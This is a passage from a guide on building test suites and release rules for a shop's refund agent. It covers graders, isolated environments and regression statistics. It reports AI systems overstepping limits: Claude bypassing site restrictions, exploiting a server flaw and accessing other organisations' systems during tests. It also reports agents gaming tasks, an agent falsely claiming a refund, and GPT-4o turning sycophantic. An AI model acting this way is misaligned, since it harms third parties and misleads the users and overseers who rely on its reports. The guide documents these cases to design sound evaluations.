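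The two guides disagree about writing tests before building a feature. Anthropic recommends it because writing a task forces the team to decide what the feature should do. *AI Evals* generally advises against it because nobody can predict how a language model will fail, though it makes an exception for specific constraints that are clear in advance. Each argument seems right about a different part of a task. If the shop plans to let the agent arrange exchanges, the shop knows what the database should contain after a correct exchange, so it can write that check now. It doesn't yet know how the agent's explanations of exchanges will go wrong, so it can wait to write criteria for them until someone has read a few.

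### A complete refund task

The shop can turn the kettle trial into this task.

```
TASK      kettle-payment-down, version 3
SOURCE    transcript: agent reported a refund that didn't exist

The agent receives the shop's usual prompt and policy, which include rules for refunds and replies. Customers can get a full refund for damaged goods within 30 days of delivery, but the agent must verify the customer's email address before requesting a refund. If the payment service fails twice, the agent must stop, open a handover to a colleague, and tell the customer that the refund isn't confirmed yet. Each reply must be no more than 120 words.

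THE CUSTOMER (a script)
  Opens:    "My kettle arrived with a cracked lid. Order 4417.
             Can I have my money back?"
  If asked: gives the email address on the order

STARTING STATE
  Date: 20 March
  Order 4417: kettle, $38, delivered 8 March
  Order 4471: toaster, $52, delivered 2 March, same customer
  No refunds and no handovers
  Payment service: times out on every request, pays nothing

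GRADERS (all must pass)
  Code:   there is still no refund, and no order has changed
  Code:   there is exactly one handover, for order 4417
  Code:   the agent made exactly two refund requests,
          both for $38 on order 4417
  Code:   identity_first(transcript)
  Code:   word_limit(final reply)
  Judge:  the final reply tells the customer that the refund
          isn't confirmed yet

ALSO RECORD
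  Messages, tool calls, tokens and time taken
```

The task fixes the date because the order would otherwise be more than 30 days old within three weeks, which would change the correct answer. The last group of measurements doesn't affect the grade, but it lets the shop notice if a new version costs twice as much for the same result.

A scripted customer can answer only the questions its author expected. Anthropic notes that tests of conversational agents often use a second model to play the customer. That model can answer unexpected questions, but it also adds variation between trials and can make mistakes.

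### What the agent can't know

Every requirement in the graders is stated in what the agent receives. If the shop also required the label "urgent" on the handover but didn't tell the agent, the agent could follow every instruction and still fail.

Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer, had this fault. According to Anthropic, an audit showed that a task could ask the agent to write a script without saying where to save it, while the tests passed only if the script was in one particular location. In the METR tasks that asked for a certain score but required agents to exceed it, the grader contradicted the description. The shop would make the same mistake if its prompt allowed refunds of up to $100 and a grader failed a refund of exactly $100.

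Such faults are common even in suites that experts maintain. METR uses its suite to estimate an agent's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) describes a revision that removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, usually because the description was confusing, the scoring was wrong, or an agent could easily pass by cheating. These changes affected about a third of the tasks, and METR had already published results based on them.

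An inexpensive way to test a task description is to have an employee attempt the task with only the information and tools the agent gets. If the employee has to ask, for example, which queue a handover belongs in, the description is incomplete.

### Reference solutions

A reference solution is a piece of work known to pass all of a task's graders. For the kettle task, it's a recorded list of tool calls that verify the email address, request the refund twice and open the handover, followed by a reply to the customer. Running it shows that the task is possible and that the graders accept at least one correct answer. It should use only the agent's own tools, because reaching the right end state by editing the database directly doesn't show that the agent could do the same.

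Anthropic warns that when a current model fails every one of many trials of a task, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard. A reference solution helps to tell which. If it fails, the task, its graders or its environment is at fault. If it passes, the task is possible, but the graders may still reject every other good answer. A second solution that takes a different route, such as checking the policy before the order, would catch some of these grader errors.

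A reference solution can't show whether the graders fail bad work. *AI Evals* recommends testing each condition in a code check with examples that should pass and examples that should fail. As failing examples for this task, the shop can store the original kettle reply, a transcript with three refund requests, and one in which the agent opened a handover for the toaster. If any of these passes, a grader needs fixing before anyone runs the agent.

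### Cases where the behaviour should not occur

Suppose the shop writes 20 tasks in which the agent should hand the case to a colleague. An agent that hands over every request would pass the handover check in all of them. A developer who improved the prompt using only these tasks could easily produce such an agent.

When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude chatbot, the team wanted the model to search when a question needed current information but not when it could answer from its training. The tests therefore included both kinds of question, such as what the weather is and who founded Apple. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompt and the tests.

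For each behaviour it wants, the shop can write at least one task in which that behaviour would be wrong.

| Behaviour | A task where it's right | A task where it's wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a refund | Kettle with a cracked lid, 12 days after delivery | Unopened coffee grinder, 35 days after delivery |
| Offer store credit | The same grinder after 35 days | The same grinder after 75 days, when the 60-day limit has passed |
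| Hand over to a colleague | The payment service fails twice | The payment service works |
| Explain a deduction | Return with a 10% restocking fee | Damaged item with no fee |
| Ask which order | Customer with two kettles gives no order number | Customer gives the order number |

Each column needs its own score. If the agent goes from 90% in both columns to 100% in the first and 80% in the second, the average stays at 90%, but more customers get a refund, an offer or a question that they shouldn't get.

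The second column also needs graders that check what the agent should do instead, such as refusing the refund and explaining why. Otherwise an agent that does nothing could pass, as in τ-bench's impossible airline tasks.

### Capability tasks and regression tasks

A capability task tests something the agent can't yet do reliably. Anthropic advises choosing tasks with a low pass rate at first, so that there is room for improvement. A regression task tests something the agent already does well. Its pass rate should be close to 100%, so a failure suggests that a change has broken something.

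Tasks move from the first group to the second as the agent improves. Suppose the agent passes the new kettle task in 3 of 10 trials. After the shop clarifies the instruction about failed payments, it passes 7. Then the developers make the payment tool's error message more specific, and the agent passes all 10, both in that version and in the next two. The shop moves the task into the regression group. The task hasn't changed, but from then on a failure means a loss of quality, not a skill that the agent has still to acquire. (How many trials the shop needs before the move depends on how small a decline it wants to notice.)

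*AI Evals* says that a team whose agent passes every test probably isn't testing it hard enough, and suggests that a pass rate of 70% may be more informative. This is good advice for capability tasks, though it seems to conflict with Anthropic's target for regression tasks.

Regression tasks and capability tasks should have separate scores. Suppose the agent passes all 60 of the shop's regression tasks and 6 of its 20 capability tasks, or 82.5% overall. A new version that passes 57 regression tasks and 9 capability tasks also scores 82.5%, even though three tasks that used to work now fail. Descript, the video-editing company, runs one suite to measure quality and another to detect regressions.

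### When the agent passes almost everything

A suite is saturated when the agent passes every solvable task. The suite can still detect regressions, but it can't show whether a new model is better than the current one, because the score can't go any higher.

Saturation can therefore hide real improvement. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, which makes code review tools. Qodo was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests asked for code in a single attempt, while the model's gains were on longer and more complex work. Qodo then built new tests in which the model worked as an agent, which showed the progress much more clearly.

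Measurements become less certain well before an agent passes every task. In METR's revised suite, only 31 of 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* marks any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks. METR added this warning in May 2026, along with an early result for Claude Mythos Preview. When so few tasks are hard enough for a model to fail, small choices in the analysis also affect the estimates more. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% but changed those for older models less (METR, 2026).

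Adding hard tasks helps make estimates of an agent's ability more precise. When METR's revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the top of the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The shop could add customers who return three items under three different rules, or who change their minds halfway through. Before adding them, it should read the remaining failures, because many may come from faulty tasks, as they did in CORE-Bench.

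A perfect score shows only that the agent handles the situations in the suite, not that it is ready for customers. Huo and colleagues point out that there is no widely accepted standard for when an agent's test suite is sufficient. Ordinary software has measures such as the share of the program's lines that the tests run, but an agent's behaviour depends on much more than its code. The shop can at least count how many of its known failure types have a task. If employees have recorded 14 types and the suite covers 9, the other 5 can return without anyone noticing.

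### A clean start for every trial

Each trial should begin from the same state, with nothing left over from earlier ones. For the kettle task, the evaluation harness has to restore the database, empty the handover queue, and clear any files, cached data or memory that the agent keeps between conversations.

Data left over from earlier trials can lower or raise an agent's score. If an earlier trial has already refunded order 4417, an agent that correctly declines to refund it again will fail. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history, the record of changes to a project's files, from previous trials. The refund agent could gain a similar advantage if the order's notes still contained a previous trial's successful reply.

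Trials that run at the same time can also affect each other. If ten trials share a computer that runs out of memory, all ten may fail for a reason unrelated to the agent. Because those failures have a single cause, counting them separately would overstate the evidence against the agent.

The shop can test for leftovers by running the reference solution, then a few trials of the agent, then the reference solution again. If the second run of the reference solution fails, something has carried over. This won't catch a leftover that helps the agent, so someone should also look through the transcripts for files or records that the task didn't supply.

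### Realistic tools without real effects

The agent being tested should have the same prompt, model, tools and harness as the one that serves customers, or the suite will be testing a different agent. Huo and colleagues recommend running complete tasks in a staging environment (a copy of the live system made for testing) and checking the files, database records and calls to outside services as well as the final reply.

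Simulated tools also have to fail the way real ones do. The kettle task needs a simulated payment service because a real one won't time out on request. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7% to 8% of tests covered security, performance, resilience and similar requirements, and most of those were about security. The shop could add versions of its tasks in which a service is unreachable or returns its data in a new format. Someone also has to compare the simulations with the real services periodically. If the real payment service starts returning a new error code, the old simulation will test a situation that no longer occurs.

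Nothing the agent does in a test may reach a real customer. The payment tool writes to a test database, and emails go to a folder that only the shop can read. The agent shouldn't have any password that works on the live system. It should be able to connect only to the simulated services, because an agent with internet access can act on systems outside the test.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. Claude also used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but cut off live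 web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

Telling the model that it's in a simulation doesn't isolate it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. To find out how often this had happened, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a set containing the fourth incident, so it then scanned about 481 million.

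Checking the test environment before each run takes much less work. The evaluation harness can try to reach an outside website and the real payment service from inside the environment, and cancel the run if either responds.

Cutting off the internet makes some tests less realistic. For example, a suite for an agent that compares prices on other shops' websites would need stored copies of the pages. The copies go out of date, but they give every trial the same information.

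### Who looks after the suite

A suite needs an owner because products, policies and customers change. Anthropic found it worked best for a dedicated team to maintain the shared software while product teams and experts wrote most of the tasks and ran them. Anthropic also encourages product managers and salespeople to contribute tasks with help from a programming agent. In the shop, a developer could own the evaluation harness while the employee who handles refunds decides what each task should require.

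Each result should be stored with the versions of the task, rubric, judge, model, prompt and tools that produced it. When a task changes, its old results are no longer comparable with new ones. When METR revised its suite, the estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time for time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation, and most of the new estimates were within the old uncertainty ranges. But a reader who compared an old score for one model with a new score for another could have mistaken a change in the test for a difference between the models.

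The shop can fix this by running the current agent on the revised suite before testing the next version. It should do so while it still has access to the current agent's model. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

Some tasks should eventually be removed from the suite. If the shop extends its refund period from 30 to 45 days, the task with the 35-day-old coffee grinder will reward an agent for applying the old policy, so someone has to rewrite or remove it. *AI Evals* also suggests running a test less often, or retiring it, once it always passes, starting with expensive ones that use a judge model. That makes sense for a task about tone that has passed for a year. But the value of a regression task also depends on the harm it could catch, so retiring a task that detects double refunds makes less sense when it costs a few cents to run and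 could prevent a serious loss.

### Which changes should trigger a run

Anthropic recommends running automated tests on every change to the agent and every model upgrade. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists several changes that don't touch the application's code: new model versions, edited prompts, changes to how the system retrieves documents, and changes to the documents themselves. A team that runs tests only when a programmer submits code could miss all of these.

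| Change | What the shop runs |
|---|---|
| Prompt, tool or agent harness | Regression tasks at once, capability tasks before release |
| Model | Both groups, and someone reads a sample of transcripts |
| Refund policy or other documents | Regression tasks, after updating those the change affects |
| Task or code grader | Reference solutions and stored bad examples, then the current agent |
| Judge model or rubric | The new grader on stored transcripts, with no new trials |
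| No known change | Regression tasks once a week |

A change of harness belongs in the table even if it looks like routine maintenance. When METR switched evaluation software, it compared five models on the same tasks in both systems. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in the old one, probably because its prompts and tools suited them better. The weekly run covers unannounced changes, such as a provider updating a model without changing its name.

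The suite can detect only the failures its tasks test for, so the shop also has to keep reading new transcripts. *AI Evals* recommends repeating error analysis after new features, prompt updates, model switches and major fixes, with at least 100 new transcripts each time. Teams typically do this every two to four weeks. Between rounds, *AI Evals* suggests reading 10 to 20 transcripts a week, mainly unusual ones, such as very long conversations or those with several retries. The shop can then add a task for each new kind of failure it confirms.

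## Deciding whether a new version is worse

When a new version of the refund agent fails a task that the old one passed, the new version may be worse or may have failed by chance. Blocking a release if any test fails, as teams often do with ordinary software, therefore works badly for agents. An agent that passes each of 100 tasks 99% of the time will pass all 100 in only 37% of runs (0.99¹⁰⁰), so the rule would block 63% of releases even if nobody had changed anything. With the shop's 60 regression tasks, it would block about 45%.

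Rerunning the suite until everything passes doesn't fix this. With up to three runs of the 100 tasks, an unchanged agent would pass them all in at least one run 75% of the time, but a version whose pass rate on each task had dropped to 98% would still do so 35% of the time.

### One success or success every time

Two measures describe how an agent does over several trials of a task. **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and **pass^k** is the probability that all k succeed. If the agent passes 75% of trials, then

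pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%

Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, such as a program that proposes several solutions for a developer to choose from. It recommends pass^k for agents that deal with customers, who expect the agent to work every time.

A team has to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Suppose the refund agent always passes one task and passes another half the time. Its average pass rate is 75%, but its pass^3 is 100% on the first task and 12.5% on the second, which averages to 56%.

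A small decline looks larger in pass^k. If a task's pass rate falls from 99% to 97%, pass^10 falls from 90% to 74%. Pass^10 shows more clearly what the decline means for someone who relies on the agent repeatedly, but it doesn't make the decline easier to distinguish from chance, because both measures are calculated from the same trials.

### Comparing two versions task by task

Suppose the shop's suite has grown to 200 tasks, and it runs the old and new versions once on each.

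| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 162 | 18 |
| Old version fails | 8 | 12 |

The old version passes 180 tasks (90%) and the new one 170 (85%), a net loss of 5 points. McNemar's test uses only the 26 tasks on which the versions differ. If neither version were better, each of those tasks would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 in 26 tosses:

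p = 2 × [C(26,0) + C(26,1) + … + C(26,8)] / 2²⁶ ≈ 0.076

C(26,i) is the number of ways to choose i tasks out of 26, and we multiply by 2 to include uneven splits in either direction. The result is inconclusive at the usual threshold of 0.05. The new version may well be worse, but a gap at least this large would also appear about one time in 13 if the versions were equally good.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided version of this test, which counts only splits that favour the old version. That halves the p-value to 0.038, which is below the threshold. A one-sided test suits a release decision because nobody wants to block an improvement. But at the same threshold, it wrongly blocks up to 5% of unchanged versions, compared with 2.5% for the two-sided test. The shop has to choose a test before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick the one that gives the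 answer it wants. The examples here use the two-sided test.

An error bar shows how large the loss could be, which a p-value doesn't. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating it from the difference on each task. Each task counts as −1 if only the old version passes, +1 if only the new one does, and 0 otherwise. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Here it is 2.5 points, so the 95% interval for the loss runs from almost zero to 10 points.

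This interval just excludes zero, although the exact test didn't reach significance. Miller's formula is an approximation that works best with many tasks, so the exact test is safer with only 26 changed verdicts. When two reasonable methods disagree about significance, the shop should collect more evidence.

Comparing the two pass rates as if they came from different tasks would give a standard error of 3.3 points instead of 2.5. Pairing the results by task reduces the uncertainty because both versions tend to pass and fail the same tasks. It requires no extra runs if the shop has kept the result for each task.

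Miller also recommends reporting the number of tasks and the standard error next to every score. In an invented example, one model beats another by 2.7 and 3.1 points on two benchmarks and loses by 2.5 points on a third. Only the 2.5-point difference is statistically significant, partly because that benchmark has 5,000 questions, so the second model is the better choice even though it wins on fewer benchmarks.

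### How many tasks it takes

The number of tasks needed depends on the smallest loss the shop wants to detect and on how many verdicts change between versions. With one trial per task, Miller's formula becomes

n ≈ 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

where d is the share of tasks on which the verdict changes and δ is the net loss. The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real loss of size δ in 80% of comparisons. In the shop's comparison, 26 of 200 verdicts changed, so d is 0.13.

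| Net loss to detect | Paired tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 95 |
| 7 points | about 200 |
| 5 points | about 400 |
| 3 points | about 1,100 |
| 1 point | about 10,200 |

The shop's 200 tasks can reliably detect a 7-point loss, but they would detect a 3-point loss only about 22% of the time. A loss of that size matters in a real product (Claude Code has had one of about 3%). At the shop's earlier estimate of $20 per bad reply, a 3-point loss would cost $600 per 1,000 requests if every extra bad reply reached a customer.

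Detecting a loss takes fewer tasks when a change affects few verdicts. *When LLMs get significantly worse* mainly studies models optimised to run more efficiently, and its tests detected losses as small as 0.3%. An optimised model probably gives the same answer as the original on most questions, so even a few extra losses are detectable. A new prompt or a different model usually changes many more verdicts in both directions.

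### Why ten trials of one task aren't ten tasks

Running each of the shop's 200 tasks ten times gives 2,000 results, but they are not independent. If the new version has trouble with payment failures, it will tend to fail the kettle task in all ten trials. Those failures are strong evidence about the kettle task but weak evidence about other requests. Miller therefore averages each task's trials first, then calculates the standard error from those averages.

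Repeated trials reduce the uncertainty caused by the agent's randomness, but not the uncertainty caused by the limited selection of tasks. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, going from one trial to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Even unlimited trials would reduce it only to about 6.6.

The shop can run the old version twice to measure how often results differ by chance. If the two runs disagree on 10% of tasks, most of the 13% disagreement between versions is probably chance. Running each task five times would reduce the number of tasks needed to detect a 3-point loss from 1,100 to about 430, but it would nearly double the total number of trials. This makes sense if writing a task costs more than running it. Even with unlimited trials, the shop would need about 250 tasks, more than it has.

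This applies when the shop wants to know how the agent will handle requests like those in the suite. If the shop only wants to know whether the agent has become worse at the kettle task, repeated trials of that task provide the evidence it needs.

Closely related tasks create a similar problem. If the shop writes ten versions of the kettle task that differ only in the product's name, the agent will probably pass or fail most of them together. Miller calls such groups clusters and gives a formula for the standard error that accounts for them. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this formula gave a standard error about three times as large as the simple formula, which treats every question as independent.

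Some teams set the temperature to zero so that the model always picks the most likely next token. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce variation. A temperature of zero can change the average score and make the agent always pass a task that it would otherwise pass 60% of the time.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for detecting regressions in agents, adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to the usual pass and fail. To test whether an agent meets a required pass rate, the framework calculates a 95% interval from the trials. The verdict is pass if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, fail if the whole interval is below it, and inconclusive otherwise. For example, if the required rate is 85%, an agent that passes 90% of its trials gets an inconclusive verdict after 50 or 100 trials and a pass after 200.

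The framework uses the Wilson interval, which still gives a reasonable range when an agent passes every trial. If the refund agent passes 60 out of 60 trials, the simplest formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the shop were certain that the agent never fails. The Wilson interval for the agent's pass rate runs from 94% to 100%.

Bhardwaj's rule for comparing two versions returns a fail only if the drop is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. It returns a pass only if the result is not significant and the test had enough trials to detect such a drop. Requiring enough trials prevents the common mistake of running ten tasks, finding "no significant difference", and concluding that the new version is no worse, when a test that small would miss most regressions.

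The shop's 200-task comparison is inconclusive under this rule. The p-value is above 0.05, and the suite is too small to rule out a 3-point loss.

### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

A sequential test checks the evidence after every trial and stops once the evidence is strong enough, so it usually needs fewer trials than a fixed-size test. Bhardwaj uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which tracks how much more likely the results would be if the agent had regressed than if it hadn't.

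Suppose the new version fails a regression task that the old one passed 99% of the time. The shop wants to know whether the pass rate is still 99% or has dropped to 90%. It starts a new series of trials with a ratio of 1 and updates it after each trial:

- After a pass, multiply the ratio by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91.
- After a failure, multiply it by 0.10/0.01, or 10.

The shop accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. With these error rates, the task passes when the ratio falls to 0.105 (0.10/0.95) and fails when it reaches 18 (0.90/0.05). It takes 24 passes with no failures to clear the task. One failure raises the number of passes needed to 48, and two failures within the first 19 trials fail the task. If the shop reaches its maximum number of trials before the ratio reaches either limit, the result is inconclusive.

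The failure that prompted the retest doesn't count towards the ratio. The shop retested this task because it had failed, so including that failure would bias the result against the new version.

An ordinary p-value isn't valid under this repeated checking. If the shop ran McNemar's test after every 20 tasks and stopped the first time p fell below 0.05, it would block far more than 5% of unchanged versions, because each look is another chance for a false alarm. A sequential test's stopping limits account for these repeated looks. When the shop uses one across a whole suite, it should run the tasks in random order, because a group of hard tasks at the start could end the test too soon.

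### What AgentAssay measured

Bhardwaj tested AgentAssay in 7,605 trials, using five models and three kinds of agent, at a total cost of $227. The sequential test stopped after 22 trials on average, 78% fewer than the 100 in the fixed-size test.

But every agent in that comparison passed every trial, so the test always ended as early as possible and the average of 22 trials had no variation. An agent that sometimes fails would need more trials. The pass rate also never dropped, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method catches a real regression. Bhardwaj plans experiments with deliberately introduced faults.

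The framework can also summarise each transcript in 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and what the run cost. A statistical test compares these summaries between groups of runs. The test detected a change in behaviour 86% of the time, while the pass rate stayed the same throughout and so detected none. But a change in behaviour isn't necessarily a loss of quality. If a new version of the refund agent wrote shorter replies and skipped an unnecessary lookup, the test could flag the difference even though customers would consider the new version better. The shop could use such a warning to decide which transcripts to read, but it shouldn't block a release because of it.

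Bhardwaj also reports a saving of 100% for the full system, which analysed stored transcripts instead of running an agent. Stored transcripts can show, for example, whether past runs broke a rule or which tools they used. They can't show whether a new version is worse, because a version that has never run has no transcripts. Bhardwaj acknowledges this in one of the paper's theorems, which limits the saving for regression tests to reusing the old version's results. That roughly halves the number of new runs.

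The figure of 100 trials for the fixed-size test also depends on the pass rate, the size of the drop to be detected, and the desired power. Bhardwaj's formula gives about 100 trials of each version on one task to detect a 10-point drop with 90% power when the pass rate is near 95%. At a pass rate of 90%, it gives about 190. Detecting a 3-point drop would take about 11 times as many trials as detecting a 10-point one, so few teams could run enough trials to detect small losses separately on every task.

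### Comparing groups of related tasks

An average can rise while the agent gets worse at one kind of request. Suppose another new version of the refund agent produces these results on the 200 tasks.

| Kind of request | Tasks | Old version passes | New version passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods | 80 | 72 | 78 |
| Late returns | 60 | 54 | 57 |
| Deductions | 40 | 36 | 38 |
| Payment failures | 20 | 18 | 11 |
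| Total | 200 | 180 (90%) | 184 (92%) |

A new version can improve the total score by 2 points while its pass rate on payment-failure tasks drops from 90% to 55%. A group of related tasks like these is called a **slice**.

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, argue that regression tests should check slices of the data. They had five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family label online comments as toxic or not, using four prompts. When one model replaced another, 10.9% of verdicts changed from right to wrong, so treating each comment as a separate test would have raised constant alarms. The overall score was too coarse, because in 87.9% of the cases where it improved, at least one previously correct verdict had become wrong. In a set of GitHub discussions, 90% of the new errors were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set.

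The models are long out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Ma and colleagues also found that one update lowered accuracy by 9.6 points with the simplest prompt but raised it with a prompt that included examples. So if the refund agent gets worse after a model change, the shop should try other prompts before rejecting the new model.

The shop can define its slices by hand, but a large suite may have no obvious groups. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) forms slices automatically from the old version's transcripts. It measures ten features of each transcript, such as the share of steps the agent spent testing its work. A search algorithm then groups tasks with similar features and mostly the same result, pass or fail. After a change, the new version runs only one to four tasks from each slice. *CASPER* uses those results to rank the slices by how likely they are to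 have regressed, so developers can examine the most likely ones first.

Muse and colleagues applied this to an agent that fixes the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. They tested four changes.

| Change | Old score | New score | Slices that regressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
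| New instructions for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Tool calls instead of commands written as text | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The overall score rose after three of the changes, but some slices regressed each time. Ranking the slices, rather than examining them in random order, improved a measure of how early the regressed ones appeared in the list. The improvement was 8% to 34% with one task per slice and 37% to 46% with four, but using four meant running about 200 of the 500 tasks. These comparisons used equal numbers of regressed and other slices, which isn't how they occur in practice.

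Many of the regressed slices may be false alarms. Muse and colleagues counted a slice as regressed if it had even one more failure than before, and the slices contained only 5 to 19 tasks. The method also favours slices where the old version passed almost everything, and a slice with a perfect score can only stay the same or get worse. If the old version would pass each task in a perfect nine-task slice again 97% of the time, that slice would appear to regress in 24% of reruns with no change to the agent. Running the old version a second time would show how many slices regress by chance.

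### False alarms from many slices

Checking many slices produces false alarms even with a proper significance test. If the shop tests 20 slices at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 64%.

Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction to account for testing many slices at once. With 20 slices, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/20, the next smallest at most 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its limit. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes regressions in small slices very hard to detect. In a slice of ten tasks, all ten would have to change from pass to fail for the p-value from McNemar's test to fall below 0.05/20.

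The same problem arises with the shop's four slices. Suppose that among the 20 payment tasks, the new version fails eight that the old one passed and passes one that the old one failed. The p-value is 0.039, which would be significant if this were the only slice. With four slices, the limit for the smallest p-value is 0.0125, so the result is inconclusive.

The shop should therefore choose a few slices in advance, based on what could hurt customers, and make each as large as it can. If the new version looks worse on one of them, the shop should rerun both versions on that slice and use only the new results, because the original results are biased by picking the slice that looked bad. Meanwhile, someone can read the eight failed transcripts. If the agent promised a refund after the payment service timed out in all eight, the shop has found the fault without needing a smaller p-value.

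### A release rule for the refund agent

AgentAssay turns its three verdicts into three decisions: release the new version, block it, or send the case to a person. The shop can use the same decisions but treat severe failures separately from small average losses.

As with the vetoes in the shop's rubric, one confirmed severe failure, such as a false refund claim, a double payment or a refund without an identity check, is enough to block the release. The shop doesn't need a significance test, because one case already shows that the agent can fail this way. Someone should first read the transcript to make sure that the grader or the test environment didn't cause the failure. If the old version fails in the same way, blocking the new one won't protect customers, and the shop has to fix both.

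One trial of each task isn't enough to find rare failures. If an agent makes a false refund claim in 10% of trials, a single trial will miss it nine times out of ten. The shop could choose the 15 tasks most likely to reveal a severe failure and run each 20 times. If none of the 300 trials contains a severe failure, the shop can be 95% confident that the average rate on those tasks is below 1%. The checks that run before each payment still have to stay in place, because this result doesn't prove the agent is safe.

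For an average loss, the shop decides in advance that 3 points is the most it will tolerate. The full rule is:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| A person confirms a severe failure | Block |
| An ordinary regression task fails once | Retest it with the sequential test, and block if it fails |
| A slice chosen in advance looks worse | Run both versions on it again, and block if the loss is significant |
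| The net loss is at least 3 points and p is below 0.05 | Block |
| The 95% interval rules out a loss of 3 points or more, and nothing above blocks the release | Release |
| Anything else | Add tasks or trials up to a fixed budget, then a person decides |

Retesting adds little work. If the agent still passes each of its 60 regression tasks 99% of the time, fewer than one task per run will, on average, need a retest.

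With only 200 tasks, comparing averages will often be inconclusive. If 13% of verdicts change, the new version has to score about 2 points higher than the old one before the interval rules out a 3-point loss. So whoever decides needs to know what the shop would gain from the change. If the new version only rewords a prompt, the shop can keep the old one until it has more evidence. If the provider is about to withdraw the old model, the shop has to choose the best replacement available.

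In the first comparison, the new version failed 18 tasks that the old one passed and passed 8 that the old one failed, which doesn't settle whether it is worse on average. If two of the 18 failures are false refund claims, the shop blocks the release. If all 18 are replies a few words over the limit, and the 8 gains are cases where customers now get the right refund, the person deciding could reasonably release it.

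## Regressions that test suites missed

The shop's release rule can block a new version only for losses that its tests reveal. OpenAI and Anthropic have each released changes that looked good in testing, then withdrew them after users complained. Both companies published accounts of what went wrong. Outsiders can't check most of the details, but both companies admitted mistakes they had no obvious reason to invent.

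### A quality that no release test measured

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including one that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward.

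Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations on stored prompts, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. These users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update.

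The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI didn't report an experiment that confirmed this. The A/B test was poorly suited to finding the problem because it measured whether people liked the responses, and people often like being agreed with. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

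OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B results look good. Taking testers' doubts more seriously makes sense, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. A team can treat a vague doubt as a reason to investigate. For example, if an employee thinks a new refund agent "gives in too easily", the team can write a task in which a customer wrongly insists that the policy allows refunds for 60 days.

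### Faults in the servers

Users can also get worse responses from a model that nobody has changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes faults in the systems that run Claude.

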